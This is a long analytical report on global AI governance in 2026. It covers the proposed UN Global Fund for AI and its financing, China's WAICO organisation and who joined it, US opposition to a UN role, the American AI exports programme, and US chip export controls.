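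On the AI divide, the panel is concerned about who can influence how AI develops, as well as who can use it. A country that relies on foreign models and cloud services may gain access to AI but lose practical control over standards, safeguards and how well the systems suit local needs. The panel thinks countries may have to form coalitions to pool the data, money, compute, energy and skilled people that developing AI requires. It adds that the Global Fund "may help", but it has not assessed whether the fund would work.

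The panel's findings also leave a difficult choice about what such a fund should buy. The July report describes compute inside a country's borders as increasingly necessary for its autonomy and security. The panel's November brief on capacity-building found that adapting open models on rented compute can work at modest cost. These findings can both be true, because the report is about independence and the brief is about getting useful results, but a poor country with $10 million to spend can't fully pursue both goals.

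### The network of centres

In Geneva on 5 July 2026, the day before the Dialogue, research and training centres formally launched the UN-supported Global Network of Centers for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building. Fudan University lists signatories from Brazil, Cambodia, China, Ethiopia, Germany, Guinea, India, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Saudi Arabia, Senegal, Vietnam and the African Union.

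Fudan counts members from 19 countries and organisations. Zambia did not sign at the launch, though it could be among the other six. The German member, HIIG (2026), a Berlin institute for research on the internet and society, reports more than 20 countries. The higher figure may include countries that had nominated a centre but not yet joined, since UN News reported that more than 20 had made nominations by mid-July. Germany's foreign office nominated HIIG, so governments have a say in who joins the network, even though its members are mostly universities and research centres.

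The network's members plan to develop shared courses, widen access to open computing and data, and promote academic exchange. Courses are the easiest to deliver. For example, a Senegalese university could adapt an Indian course in a few months. Shared computing would probably be worth more to the poorest members, but somebody has to pay for the machines and electricity, and the network has not announced a budget. The UN official Snene (2026) cautions in *AI capacity building must turn global cooperation into measurable impact* that the network can't fill every gap in AI governance.

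China's member is Fudan's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, which opened in July 2025 with support from the Shanghai authorities. Fudan says the centre led the planning of the interim secretariat and the drafting of detailed rules, and made proposals on the charter, the list of shared resources and the main projects. Yao Xu, the centre's secretary-general and lead author of the Fudan review of Chinese AI cooperation, ran the signing ceremony as joint coordinator. These roles give a Chinese institution influence over how the network operates, at least until the network has a permanent secretariat.

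Others also claim credit. Fudan describes its centre as a joint leader with institutions from Senegal, India and other countries, while the Saudi newspaper Okaz traces the network to two Saudi bodies and Kenya. Both accounts may be right about different periods, since preparations took nearly two years and the Fudan centre existed only in the second year. The organisers held their first in-person planning meeting in Chennai, India, in November 2025. China therefore had a large part in designing the network, but it is not simply a Chinese project under a UN name.

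### How the Global Fund would work

In September 2024, a UN advisory body on AI recommended a global fund to "put a floor under the AI divide". That month, in the Global Digital Compact, governments asked Guterres for "innovative voluntary financing options" and emphasised money from companies and philanthropy, according to the United Nations' *Objective 5.9*. By asking for voluntary options, governments avoided having to fund AI capacity through compulsory contributions like those every member makes to the UN's regular budget.

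Guterres replied in July 2025 with the United Nations report that also sorts countries into five tiers. He proposed a pooled fund with an initial $1 billion to $3 billion. Over two to four years, the fund would help a group of countries move from tier 0, the lowest, to tier 1, and some of them towards tier 2. It would give priority to tier 0 countries, then to tier 1 countries where appropriate.

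Most of these countries are likely to be least developed, landlocked or small island states. The UN calls the 92 members in these groups vulnerable. Zambia is landlocked and near the bottom of tier 1, so it would probably qualify but might have to wait behind countries with less.

A steering committee of donors, UN bodies and representatives of the recipients would guide the fund's operations. Independent technical panels would assess proposed investments. A separate advisory group would give smaller donors and civil society a say, "without undue preponderance of commercial interests". The fund would publish contributions and decisions, report results every year, and close once it had met its goals.

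Guterres did not specify how many votes donors and recipients would each have. The split matters because a pooled fund takes away some of the usual advantages of giving aid. A government that gives $100 million directly can choose the countries, put its flag on the data centre and favour its own companies, whereas in a pooled fund a committee decides how to spend the money. This benefits recipients but gives donors a reason to keep their money in their own programmes.

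Guterres's main model is the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which has paid out more than $65 billion since 2002. It releases money as countries meet agreed targets. This discourages waste, but countries with few skilled officials are the most likely to miss their targets. Progress in AI is also harder to measure than progress in health care. A health fund can count the people on treatment, but an AI fund might reward a government for adopting a national strategy, which takes far less work than carrying one out.

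### Why existing money leaves gaps

Large sums have already been announced for AI capacity. In early 2025 a summit on AI in Africa resolved to create a $60 billion fund for the continent, and the European Union announced €200 billion of investment in AI. Both figures are many times larger than anything Guterres has asked for.

Guterres gave several reasons why recent funding announcements aren't enough. Many plans are still preliminary, and several were announced without a clear source of money. Many existing funds also serve only one country or one part of a region. Even if the African fund reached all 54 African countries, 48 vulnerable states elsewhere might get nothing. A small Pacific island may have no rich neighbour or regional bank with an AI programme.

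Existing UN funds, such as the Joint SDG Fund, aren't a good fit either. According to the advisory body, they struggle to raise private money, have little expertise in AI and do not always pay governments directly. Guterres warned that new schemes could duplicate each other's work, compete for the same donors and produce many trial projects that never grow.

That last problem could apply to the Global Fund too, since it would be one more fund. His answer was a coordination platform where funders would share plans, agree on goals and use common measures of success. The platform would not hand out money, so it could start without the fund. It might be the easier half of his proposal to achieve, although donors would still have to change overlapping plans.

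### Where the money might come from

Governments and philanthropies would provide most of the fund's money. Guterres also suggested several less usual sources.

Under a **voluntary charge on transactions**, large technology platforms would give between 0.01 and 0.05 per cent of the value of certain transactions. Raising $3 billion would require $6 trillion of transactions at the higher rate, or $30 trillion at the lower rate, which is about a quarter of the world's yearly output. Guterres did not say which transactions would count. The rate is so low that customers would hardly notice it, but a company that joined would pay a charge its rivals could avoid.

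Guterres's example is a charge on airline tickets that has raised over $2.5 billion for the health agency Unitaid since 2006. At that rate of about $130 million a year, raising $3 billion would take 23 years. Passengers in the countries that adopted the charge had to pay it, whereas the platforms' contribution would be a donation. He also suggested a similar donation from exchanges for cryptocurrencies and other digital assets.

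The **bond** idea copies a scheme that pays for vaccines. Donor governments sign legally binding pledges to pay over 10 to 20 years. The World Bank sells investors bonds backed by those pledges, and the vaccine alliance Gavi gets the money at once. The donors' payments later repay the investors. The bonds nearly doubled Gavi's funding in the scheme's first five years.

Bonds make donors' money available sooner without adding to it, and interest uses up part of it. Vaccinating a child early can prevent a lifetime of harm, so the speed justifies the interest. Guterres thinks bonds would also suit large AI projects such as data centres. That is reasonable for the building and its power supply, which last for decades. Chips become outdated much sooner, so donors could still be paying for them long after they are out of use.

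**Debt relief.** A creditor would cancel part of a country's debt, and the country would spend an equivalent amount on AI infrastructure, skills and institutions. Zambia owes China $5.7 billion. If China cancelled 1 per cent of that on these terms, Zambia would have to spend $57 million on AI. China could do this with Zambia without waiting for the fund, but it does not appear to have offered.

The money would arrive gradually, because the country saves only as each repayment falls due. The condition also limits what the government can do with its savings. A finance minister might reasonably prefer to spend $57 million on power lines or clinics, and in Zambia power lines might also do more for AI.

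Companies could offer goods and services, such as computing time or training, at low prices and gain new customers and recruits in return. This is probably the easiest kind of help to get, because the companies benefit too. But it can tie a ministry to one supplier, since moving a working system to another company's cloud takes time and money.

Guterres cited a German course for policymakers as evidence that expertise can matter as much as money. He reported that over 87 per cent of its graduates had "implemented national AI strategies within 18 months". This can't be literally true, because a country has one strategy and a course has many graduates. It may mean that 87 per cent came from countries that then adopted a strategy, which would not show that the course led them to do so.

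### How much is $3 billion?

The value of the fund to each country depends on how many countries share it. These are simple averages, before any administrative costs.

| Countries sharing the fund | Each country's share of $1 billion | Each country's share of $3 billion | $3 billion spread over four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 92 vulnerable states | $11 million | $33 million | $8 million a year |
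| The 48 outside Africa | $21 million | $63 million | $16 million a year |
| A first group of 20 | $50 million | $150 million | $38 million a year |

Thirty-three million dollars is about half of what the first phase of Smart Zambia cost a decade ago. If the government spent it all on renting AI chips at $3 an hour each, it could rent about 1,250 for a year. A sensible plan would spend most of the money on people, data and electricity. It could then support a small cluster, a national AI centre and a few years of training, which is roughly Guterres's minimum capacity. But the country would have to pay the running costs once the grant ended, and a poor country might not be able to afford them.

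Equal shares would also give Tuvalu around $3,300 per person and Ethiopia less than 33 cents. The fund would presumably adjust for population, and Guterres's plan to begin with one group of countries suggests he doesn't intend to divide the money among all 92 at once.

The fund is tiny compared with what technology companies spend. Fortune's figures imply that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend $740 billion a year between them. At that rate, they would spend one vulnerable state's $33 million share in about 23 minutes. Their actual spending supports these plans, reaching $496.7 billion by the end of September, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI investment ticker*, which takes the figures from company filings.

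In New Delhi in February 2026, Guterres said that $3 billion was "less than one per cent of the annual revenue of a single tech company", UN News reported. That is true only of companies with revenue above $300 billion. In 2024 these included Amazon (about $638 billion), Apple ($391 billion) and Alphabet ($350 billion), but not Microsoft ($245 billion) or Meta ($165 billion). For Meta, $3 billion would have been nearly 2 per cent of revenue.

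At the Geneva Dialogue, Guterres called public support for AI capacity in developing countries "a rounding error" beside private spending on AI infrastructure, according to Johnson in *From AI to 'killer robots'*. Johnson gives the private figure as $500 trillion, which must be a slip for $500 billion, since it is several times the world's yearly output. The comparison still holds with the smaller number, so the world could afford the fund, but the companies are spending to make a profit and don't owe the UN any money.

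### Where the fund stands

Seventeen months after Guterres's report, the fund is still a proposal. The United Nations' page for tracking the financing request lists one milestone, the submission of the report, and marks it as completed. This is accurate because governments had asked only for options to consider, so they could count the task as done without anyone paying anything.

In Geneva on 6 July 2026, Guterres said he would urge the General Assembly to establish the fund, according to L'Orient Today's *UN chief urges global AI governance, warns against letting technology 'vibe-code' future* (2026). In Shanghai on 17 July, he said he would soon present recommendations for it. He does not appear to have published them by early December.

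He has little time left to do so, because he steps down at the end of the year. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) counts the fund among the initiatives that the next Secretary-General will have to build on. His successor could revive the fund, shrink it or drop it.

Pledges are lacking partly because donors can't pay into a fund that doesn't exist. They can still announce what they would give, and an early offer from a large country would make it much easier to persuade the Assembly. China is an obvious candidate, since its diplomats talk about the AI divide more than most and Fu promised in May to "mobilize more resources". China has nominated a centre for the UN network, and in July Xi promised training places, application centres and help with weather warnings. These contributions could be useful, but they aren't money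 for the fund.

A Chinese offer of $300 million, a tenth of the target, would have been the clearest way to back up the warning about rich countries. The governments whose companies lead the industry could also have offered money, but so far they and China have all waited for someone else to go first.

### Money outside the fund

The African Development Bank (AfDB), which lends to African governments and companies, has a separate initiative with the UN Development Programme (UNDP) called AI 10 Billion. *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that the two bodies were starting to implement it in October 2026, with five countries first. The target is apparently $1 billion a year, which would add up to the ten billion in the name after a decade.

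The two organisations have committed to starting in five countries, but the billions are only a target, and could include loans and private investment as well as grants. Loans must be repaid, and tier 0 and tier 1 countries struggle to attract private money, so the initiative could meet its target and still do little for the weakest of them.

AI 10 Billion has advantages over the Global Fund. A development bank already has staff, rules and borrowers, and it doesn't need a General Assembly vote. Guterres wants such banks as partners. The first real evidence of progress would be approved projects in the five countries, with amounts and start dates.

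Smaller sums are arriving through groups of allies. EconoTimes' *Quad Leaders Back AI Accelerator* (2026) reports that President Donald Trump cited a commitment of more than $85 million in November 2026, when the United States, Australia, India and Japan backed a scheme to widen access to AI in the Indo-Pacific. The whole amount is less than 3 per cent of the Global Fund's target, and the money is part of a wider aid plan. But the scheme has four named government backers, which the fund does not yet have.

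Private funding could be far larger than any of this. Anthropic has said it will commit 5 per cent of its shares to a new public benefit fund. The stake could be worth around $70 billion, or 23 times the UN's target, according to AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026). But its value depends on the share price, and Anthropic has not promised any of it to the Global Fund.

The latest proposal is for countries to share hardware. At the AI safety summit in Barbados on 23 November, participants suggested that governments, businesses and philanthropies set up regional pools of AI chips to give every country a basic level of computing power, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). This would suit small states. A cluster that sat idle most of the week in Saint Lucia could be used more fully if a dozen Caribbean countries shared it, and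 they would need only one team of engineers. The members would have to agree on which country hosts the machines, whose jobs run first and whose law protects the data. The summit's closing document urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South.

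## Why did China also found an AI organisation outside the UN?

China most likely wanted a permanent body in Shanghai with its own staff, money and technical work, which neither the Group of Friends nor a UN resolution could provide. On 16 July 2026, ten weeks after the meeting in New York, China, Zambia and 27 other countries signed an agreement to create one, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Chinese diplomats present it as a supplement to the UN. A more suspicious reading is that WAICO lets China pursue an agenda it could not get through the General Assembly. China had to agree the text of its Assembly resolution on capacity-building with Western governments, and no major Western economy has joined WAICO. But the Assembly adopted that resolution without a vote, so this reading is only partly convincing.

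### From proposal to signature

The Chinese government announced its plan for WAICO at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, according to Pandaily's *China Proposes "World AI Cooperation Organization" at WAIC 2025* (2025). The General Assembly created the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue a month later. China therefore can't have proposed WAICO out of disappointment with those bodies, though governments were already negotiating the bodies' terms and China could see how limited their powers would be.

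Xi took the proposal to the APEC summit of Asia-Pacific economies in South Korea that November, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). In June 2026 the state broadcaster CGTN (2026) described the planned organisation as China's response to the Global South's call to bridge the "digital and intelligent divide".

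Foreign minister Wang Yi signed for China, and Guterres attended the ceremony. The next day Xi called WAICO "an important milestone in the history of AI development", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The headline's claim that WAICO is the first such organisation is defensible, because the ITU and UNESCO work on AI among many other subjects, and the Global Partnership on AI, which a group of mostly rich democracies started in 2020, has no founding treaty. But "creates" was premature, since the foreign ministry was still talking about setting WAICO up in November.

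### Who joined and who stayed out

Lingua Sinica names the 29 countries that signed on 16 July. Eight more signed on 30 and 31 July, according to China Central Television (2026).

| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30–31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Asia and the Middle East | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
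| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
| Europe and the Caucasus | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia |

The table lists 37 countries, but by November China was counting 38 founding members, so one more government must have signed. China evidently treats late signatories as founders too, which has no downside for China and means slower governments don't lose status.

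The list extends beyond China's closest partners. It includes Russia, Belarus, Iran and Cuba, as expected, but also Vietnam, which has a long-running dispute with China over the South China Sea. Other members, such as Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and South Africa, also work closely with Western governments and companies.

None of the 37 belongs to the European Union or to the G7 group of rich democracies. India, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates, which are in BRICS with China, have not joined either. Singapore has also stayed out, although its national AI programme builds on Qwen, a Chinese model from Alibaba.

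Most countries in the Global South have also stayed out. Apart from China, the table lists 29 of the roughly 130 G77 countries.

WAICO has also attracted far fewer governments than the Group of Friends did. More than 80 countries attended the group's first meeting in December 2024, besides the hosts, China and Zambia. WAICO has 36 members besides those two, so at least 45 of the countries at the meeting have not joined, including the United States, France and the United Kingdom. Spain and Costa Rica, whose ambassadors spoke at the group's event in May 2025, are not among the known signatories either.

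Some of these governments may be slow rather than hostile, because joining a treaty organisation requires legal advice, a decision by ministers and often a vote in parliament. Others had an obvious chance to sign at the July conference and didn't take it. The conference drew official representatives from 102 countries and international organisations, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026).

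### What a treaty organisation can do

WAICO will be an "independent intergovernmental international organization" that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). "Independent" means it will answer to its members and not to any UN body.

Organisations like WAICO normally have legal personality, which lets them employ people, own property and sign contracts in their own name. A Group of Friends does not, so when China and Zambia's group wants to hold a workshop, the Chinese government or a UN department has to organise it. WAICO could hire its own engineers, rent a computing cluster and give members time on it. It could also collect subscriptions, if its members agree to pay them.

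The organisation aims to expand cooperation on AI under the principles of the UN Charter, widen access to AI technologies and services, and promote safe, ethical and trustworthy AI, according to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026). The RCC is a body of communications authorities from former Soviet states, six of which had signed. Forum Macao's *Brazil and China among founding members of international organisation for AI co-operation* (2026) also lists joint research as an aim.

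The RCC also gives WAICO three main functions: harmonising technical standards, making different AI systems work together, and supporting open-source development. A technical standard might set how hospitals store scans or how a ministry tests a chatbot before buying it. Common standards would help Zambia reuse a system from Kenya, or move from Huawei to another supplier without rebuilding everything. But they also favour companies whose products already meet them, and in WAICO most of those companies would be Chinese.

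How far China controls the organisation will depend on its voting and funding rules. Neither Xinhua nor the RCC explains those rules, or how many governments must ratify the agreement before it takes effect. If each member has one vote, the others could in principle outvote China. If votes depend on contributions, China would probably dominate.

China holds just over a quarter of the votes in the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which opened in Beijing in 2016. That is enough to block the largest decisions, which need a three-quarters majority. Britain, France and Germany still joined the bank at the start, so Chinese leadership alone does not explain why they have stayed out of WAICO. The bank offered them a part in financing large projects, and WAICO has yet to offer rich countries anything comparable.

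### How China squares it with the UN

Ten days before the signing, Jia Guide, China's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, addressed the first Global Dialogue. Jia said that governments should uphold the UN as the "main channel", and that digital sovereignty means countries can choose AI products "without being coerced into taking sides", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China's Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026). The ministry's account of the speech mentions the coming conference in Shanghai but not the organisation that China was about to found there.

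Fu gave the fullest explanation at a briefing in New York on 31 July. According to China Daily (2026), he said WAICO would complement and reinforce the UN's work through capacity-building, policy dialogue, technical cooperation and AI applications. He also said China regards the UN as "the main channel and the main platform" for governing AI worldwide. He argued that the UN should lead on rules while WAICO supplies practical help.

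The roles of the UN and WAICO overlap. At the same briefing, Fu also called WAICO an important step towards bringing countries together for "AI development and global governance", and Xi had said much the same in Shanghai. The UN has its own forum for policy discussion, the Global Dialogue. Calling the UN the "main" channel also leaves room for others, so WAICO can take on any amount of work without China contradicting Fu's statement.

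UN officials have been polite about the new body but have not adopted it. Guterres called it a "natural development" of the initiative that Xi launched in 2023, which places it in China's programme rather than the UN's. Gill, speaking beside Fu in New York, praised the Shanghai conference for making capacity-building an international priority. But he wanted the initiatives to complement one another, and said the UN "should remain the inclusive home for AI governance".

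A commentary in the state newspaper *Economic Daily* (2026) makes a broader case for WAICO, arguing that AI governance is fragmented, that developing countries are badly under-represented in it, and that cooperation is urgent. Fragmentation is an odd reason to found another organisation, which could add to it. Under-representation is a real problem, but the Global Dialogue drew 163 countries, more than four times WAICO's membership. Urgency is the strongest of the three arguments, because the Global Fund for AI has been pending before the General Assembly since 2025, and WAICO's 38 members could start a programme without waiting for the other 155 UN members.

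### Could China have done this in the General Assembly?

The UN General Assembly had already adopted a Chinese resolution setting out China's general ideas. The resolution had 143 co-sponsors, at least 105 of which have not joined WAICO. If China mainly wanted governments to endorse its language on equal access, the UN was the better place to seek their support.

China had to accept other governments' conditions at the UN, such as the resolution's wording on intellectual property and human rights. In WAICO, it can negotiate without the United States or the European Union taking part.

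There is little sign so far that China has used this freedom to write anything contentious into WAICO's aims. Safety, trust and wider access were already in the two resolutions that the General Assembly adopted in 2024, one of which the United States proposed. The short summaries of the aims by the RCC and the Russian news agency Sputnik (2026) both include ethics but not human rights, though summaries of that length leave out a good deal.

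Technical standards are a better candidate for an agenda that China could not pursue in the Assembly, which doesn't write them. Specialised bodies such as the ITU do, and American, European and Japanese experts have strong influence there. When Wang Yi proposed the Group of Friends in September 2024, he also objected to "using a single set of values as the sole standard for AI governance", as Lingua Sinica records. He was talking about political values rather than technical standards, but a separate organisation would help China with both. The suspicion that China founded WAICO to pursue such an agenda will look stronger if WAICO issues its own standards, and weaker if it takes drafts to the ITU for open discussion. WAICO has not yet published any standards.

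Rivalry with the United States may be another motive. PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* contrasts a Chinese path of open-source development through WAICO with an American one of export controls. That contrast resembles Beijing's own and flatters China, but Jia's remark about taking sides suggests that Chinese diplomats have American pressure in mind. WAICO can't lift American controls on chips, but it could make Chinese chips and models easier for its members to buy.

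Fu's account has some support, because countries that joined WAICO still take part in the UN's own work. Fudan University names twelve countries in the new UN-supported network of training centres, and eight of them, including Brazil, Kenya and Vietnam, have signed the WAICO agreement. The overlap also raises the risk of duplication, because both bodies aim to build skills and widen access to AI, and a small ministry can send only a limited number of people on courses.

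Members also want different things from WAICO. Maria Zakharova, the Russian foreign ministry's spokeswoman, has described AI as another area of cooperation between Moscow and Beijing, according to the Russian outlet Vesti (2026). Pakistan's ambassador to the UN, Asim Iftikhar Ahmad, told Fu's briefing that developing countries need the data, models, computing capacity and tools to develop AI themselves, as well as access to finished products. Moses Jeres, a technology specialist at Zambia's UN mission, said that compute was the "binding constraint" for most African countries, which did not lack ambition or talent. He called the commitments made in Shanghai on computing and standards "of real consequence".

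Jeres's diagnosis differs from the one Milambo and Gong Ke had given the Group of Friends, which put more weight on training engineers. The problem Jeres describes would also be harder for WAICO to solve. China can add a seminar cheaply, but computing time for several dozen countries would need a large budget every year, and China itself has a limited supply of the best chips.

### Where WAICO stands in December 2026

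The standing committee of China's legislature, the National People's Congress, ratified the agreement on 6 November, Xinhua reported. Three days later the foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said China was the first country to do so. Russia's government accepted the agreement in a decision published on 18 November. Acceptance has the same legal effect as ratification.

That decision requires Russia's foreign ministry to notify the Chinese government, which suggests that China, rather than the UN, keeps the official record of who has joined. Host countries often do this for organisations they set up, so it is weak evidence of China's intentions.

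Zambia's signature makes it a founding member in name, but it must ratify the agreement to be bound by it. Zambia's constitution requires the National Assembly to approve a treaty before ratification. That would be a good time for Assembly members to ask what Zambia will pay, how many votes it will have and how much computing time it can expect.

WAICO does not appear to have named a head, published a budget or started a project. According to Xinhua, Guo said China would work to get the organisation running and focus on practical cooperation and capacity-building for the Global South. So far, only China has made concrete offers. Xi announced the 5,000 training places and the weather-warning system in July as Chinese contributions to developing countries in general, so WAICO has not yet given Zambia anything unavailable to neighbours outside it.

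## How do the United States and other countries respond?

The United States government opposes a UN role in governing AI and offers to sell other countries American AI systems instead. By early December 2026, its export programme did not appear to have announced a sale in Africa. American controls on AI chips mainly target China, and most African buyers can still order them if they can afford to. Japan, India, the Gulf states and the European Union make their own offers, and many developing countries accept help from several sides at once.

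### Objections to the UN's role

The American position hardened within two years. In March 2024 the United States proposed the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, and in August 2025 it let the Assembly create the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue by consensus. But in February 2026 it voted against appointing the panel's members.

The Assembly appointed all 40 experts by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026). Only the United States and Paraguay, one of the few countries that recognise Taiwan, voted against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, but Ukraine supported the panel and objected only to the expert Russia had nominated. The other 72 members did not vote. Small missions often miss votes, especially when the result is certain, so their absence is poor evidence of what those governments thought.

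The American representative called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian help, and not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will determine economic and strategic competition this century. If AI does decide which countries are strongest, the leading country has little reason to let 192 others influence how fast it develops the technology.

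That argument doesn't apply well to the panel, which only reviews research. It applies slightly better to the Dialogue, because governments could one day use a yearly forum to prepare rules.

America's allies did not follow it. Cyprus welcomed the panel on behalf of the European Union and 15 other countries, including Australia, Canada, Israel and South Korea. In June an EU diplomat told the panel's chairs that "we look forward to your first report" (EEAS, *EU Statement*, 2026). The Group of 77 (2026) also supported the appointments, and its speaker regretted that anyone had called a vote. China asked the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue".

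The vote isolated the United States without stopping the panel. US opposition may matter more for funding. A government that considers the panel an overreach is unlikely to pay into the proposed Global Fund for AI, and most of the companies that could afford to contribute are American.

The United States still takes part in some UN work on technology. In the Assembly's disarmament committee, during the 2025–26 session, it joined the consensus on a text about the security of digital systems. In its *Explanation of vote*, it insisted that the new UN body for this subject must not add "exorbitant costs" to the budget.

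President Trump stated the current US position on 19 November 2026, at the APEC summit in Shenzhen, China. He said AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that need careful management. He then said "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to a Bloomberg report carried by Business Standard as *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) gives the same quote with "globalist" in place of "robust".

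The difference matters for American law because "robust" would cover strong national rules, while "globalist" would cover only international ones. Trump rejects a UN regulator in either version. Xi, his host, called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

### Selling the American "stack"

The American alternative began with the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, subtitled *Winning the Race*. According to *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), by the Berlin think tank GPPi, the plan included a programme to export the full American AI "stack", from chips and data centres to finished applications. GPPi notes that the programme got far less attention than the plan's opposition to regulation.

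The International Trade Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, took applications from April to June 2026. Companies had to apply in groups, each offering a package of hardware, data services, models, security and applications. The agency quoted its head, William Kimmitt, as saying he wanted the world's AI infrastructure to rest on "American technology, standards, and values".

Seventy-eight groups applied to the US AI export programme, three times as many as officials had expected, the news agency IANS reports in *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). Officials also warned that the Commerce and State departments had too few staff for the work. The shortage could slow the programme most in small markets, where a diplomat might spend months on a deal worth a few million dollars.

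On 16 November the Commerce Department chose the first 33 packages. It now calls them "SI exports", because the Trump administration calls all AI "Super Intelligence". American diplomats will show foreign governments a "menu" of packages, according to *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026). A government that picks one gets quicker review of export licences and a priority referral for American public financing.

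Salesforce, a business software company, leads one of the 33 groups. Its package includes its own cloud service on American infrastructure, a system for managing data, and AI agents that run on its own models or other companies'. A ministry with few technical staff might welcome the package because it wouldn't have to make the parts work together. But the ministry would also depend on one group of suppliers for every part, the kind of risk that Musenge raised when Zambia signed with Huawei.

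Critics in Washington doubt that the programme will change much. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn that it could end up approving deals that companies would pursue anyway. If Salesforce was already going to sell to a rich government, for example, a federal label would add little. The programme would achieve more by enabling sales that no company would attempt alone, such as one to a poor country with a weak credit rating.

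The Washington think tank IFP had advised the government not to limit the programme to packages the size of a data centre. Many developing countries need something smaller or are not yet sure what they want from AI. IFP also recommended counting American-run cloud services, so that customers can rent computing power without building anything. A second phase, which opened for applications on 30 November, lets companies propose single deals without the full stack. This partly matches IFP's advice and would suit a country like Zambia much better.

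### Where the deals are

By early December, less than three weeks had passed since the programme chose its first packages, so the lack of an announced African sale isn't yet a failure. The Washington Examiner opinion article *America has a plan to win the AI export race* describes sub-Saharan Africa as "earlier in the cycle and still genuinely contestable". The Gulf states, by contrast, are already committing money to AI infrastructure.

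The largest recent deal is with Qatar, a Gulf state of about three million people. In November 2026 the American government agreed to allow the export of "tens of billions of dollars" of advanced chips there, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). That means at least $20 billion, nearly seven times the target for the Global Fund.

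The deal only allows sales, so it costs the American government little. It also illustrates Fu's complaint about rich countries better than most of the examples Chinese diplomats use, since the buyer with the most money gets the most chips. But Qatar complicates the slogan, because it belongs to the Group of 77 and so counts as a developing country at the UN, although its income per person is among the highest in the world.

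The United States also works through smaller groups of partners. In June, it announced an expansion of one of these, Pax Silica (Combs, 2026, *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*). It also backs a scheme with Australia, India and Japan to widen access to AI. This scheme is closer to aid, but it covers the Indo-Pacific and so offers little to most of Africa.

### How the chip controls work

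Since October 2022 the United States has used export controls to limit China's supply of advanced AI chips. An export control usually requires the seller to get a licence, which the government can refuse or grant with conditions. American controls also cover chips made abroad with American technology, including chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan.

Chinese companies got round the restrictions by buying chips through subsidiaries in other countries or by renting computing power in foreign data centres that owned the chips legally. A licence requirement introduced in November 2023 applies to the subsidiaries because it covers companies headquartered in China wherever they operate, and American officials restated this in May 2026, according to Quartz (2026).

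The rule in force since 19 November 2026 covers renting out computing power. A seller needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre supplying "significant" computing power to companies from China or other countries under an American arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A data centre that starts supplying such customers later also needs one. Data centres that already supplied them have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence if they want to continue.

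"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so the limit equals:

12,000,000 ÷ (1,979 × 8) ≈ 758 chips

At 400 trillion useful operations a second each, 758 chips could train a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens in about four weeks. A model a hundred times as large would take more than seven years. The limit therefore allows Chinese companies enough chips for small models and everyday use, but not for training the largest models. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so a company can't easily avoid the limit by spreading its chips over several buildings.

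The second part of the rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. American officials think chips sent to these countries are at high risk of ending up in China. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they report what they do. A Malaysian cloud company must therefore wait for a licence to buy chips that an American competitor in the same city can import without one.

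### Security or discrimination?

The American case is about security. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the export controls, argues in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) that rented computing power can be used to train models for weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation. In its press release, the agency adds that companies should not be able to avoid limits on chip shipments by using the chips remotely. Restricting remote use as well as shipments is consistent, since a model trained on rented chips in Malaysia is as capable as one trained in Shanghai.

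China has long complained that such measures are discriminatory, as Fu did about an American investment rule in 2024. Fudan University similarly criticizes plans for stricter chip licensing, under which a project that bought more than 1,000 chips would probably need American approval and would have to disclose sensitive commercial information. Fudan calls this "one-way transparency" because the buyer would reveal a great deal and the American government very little.

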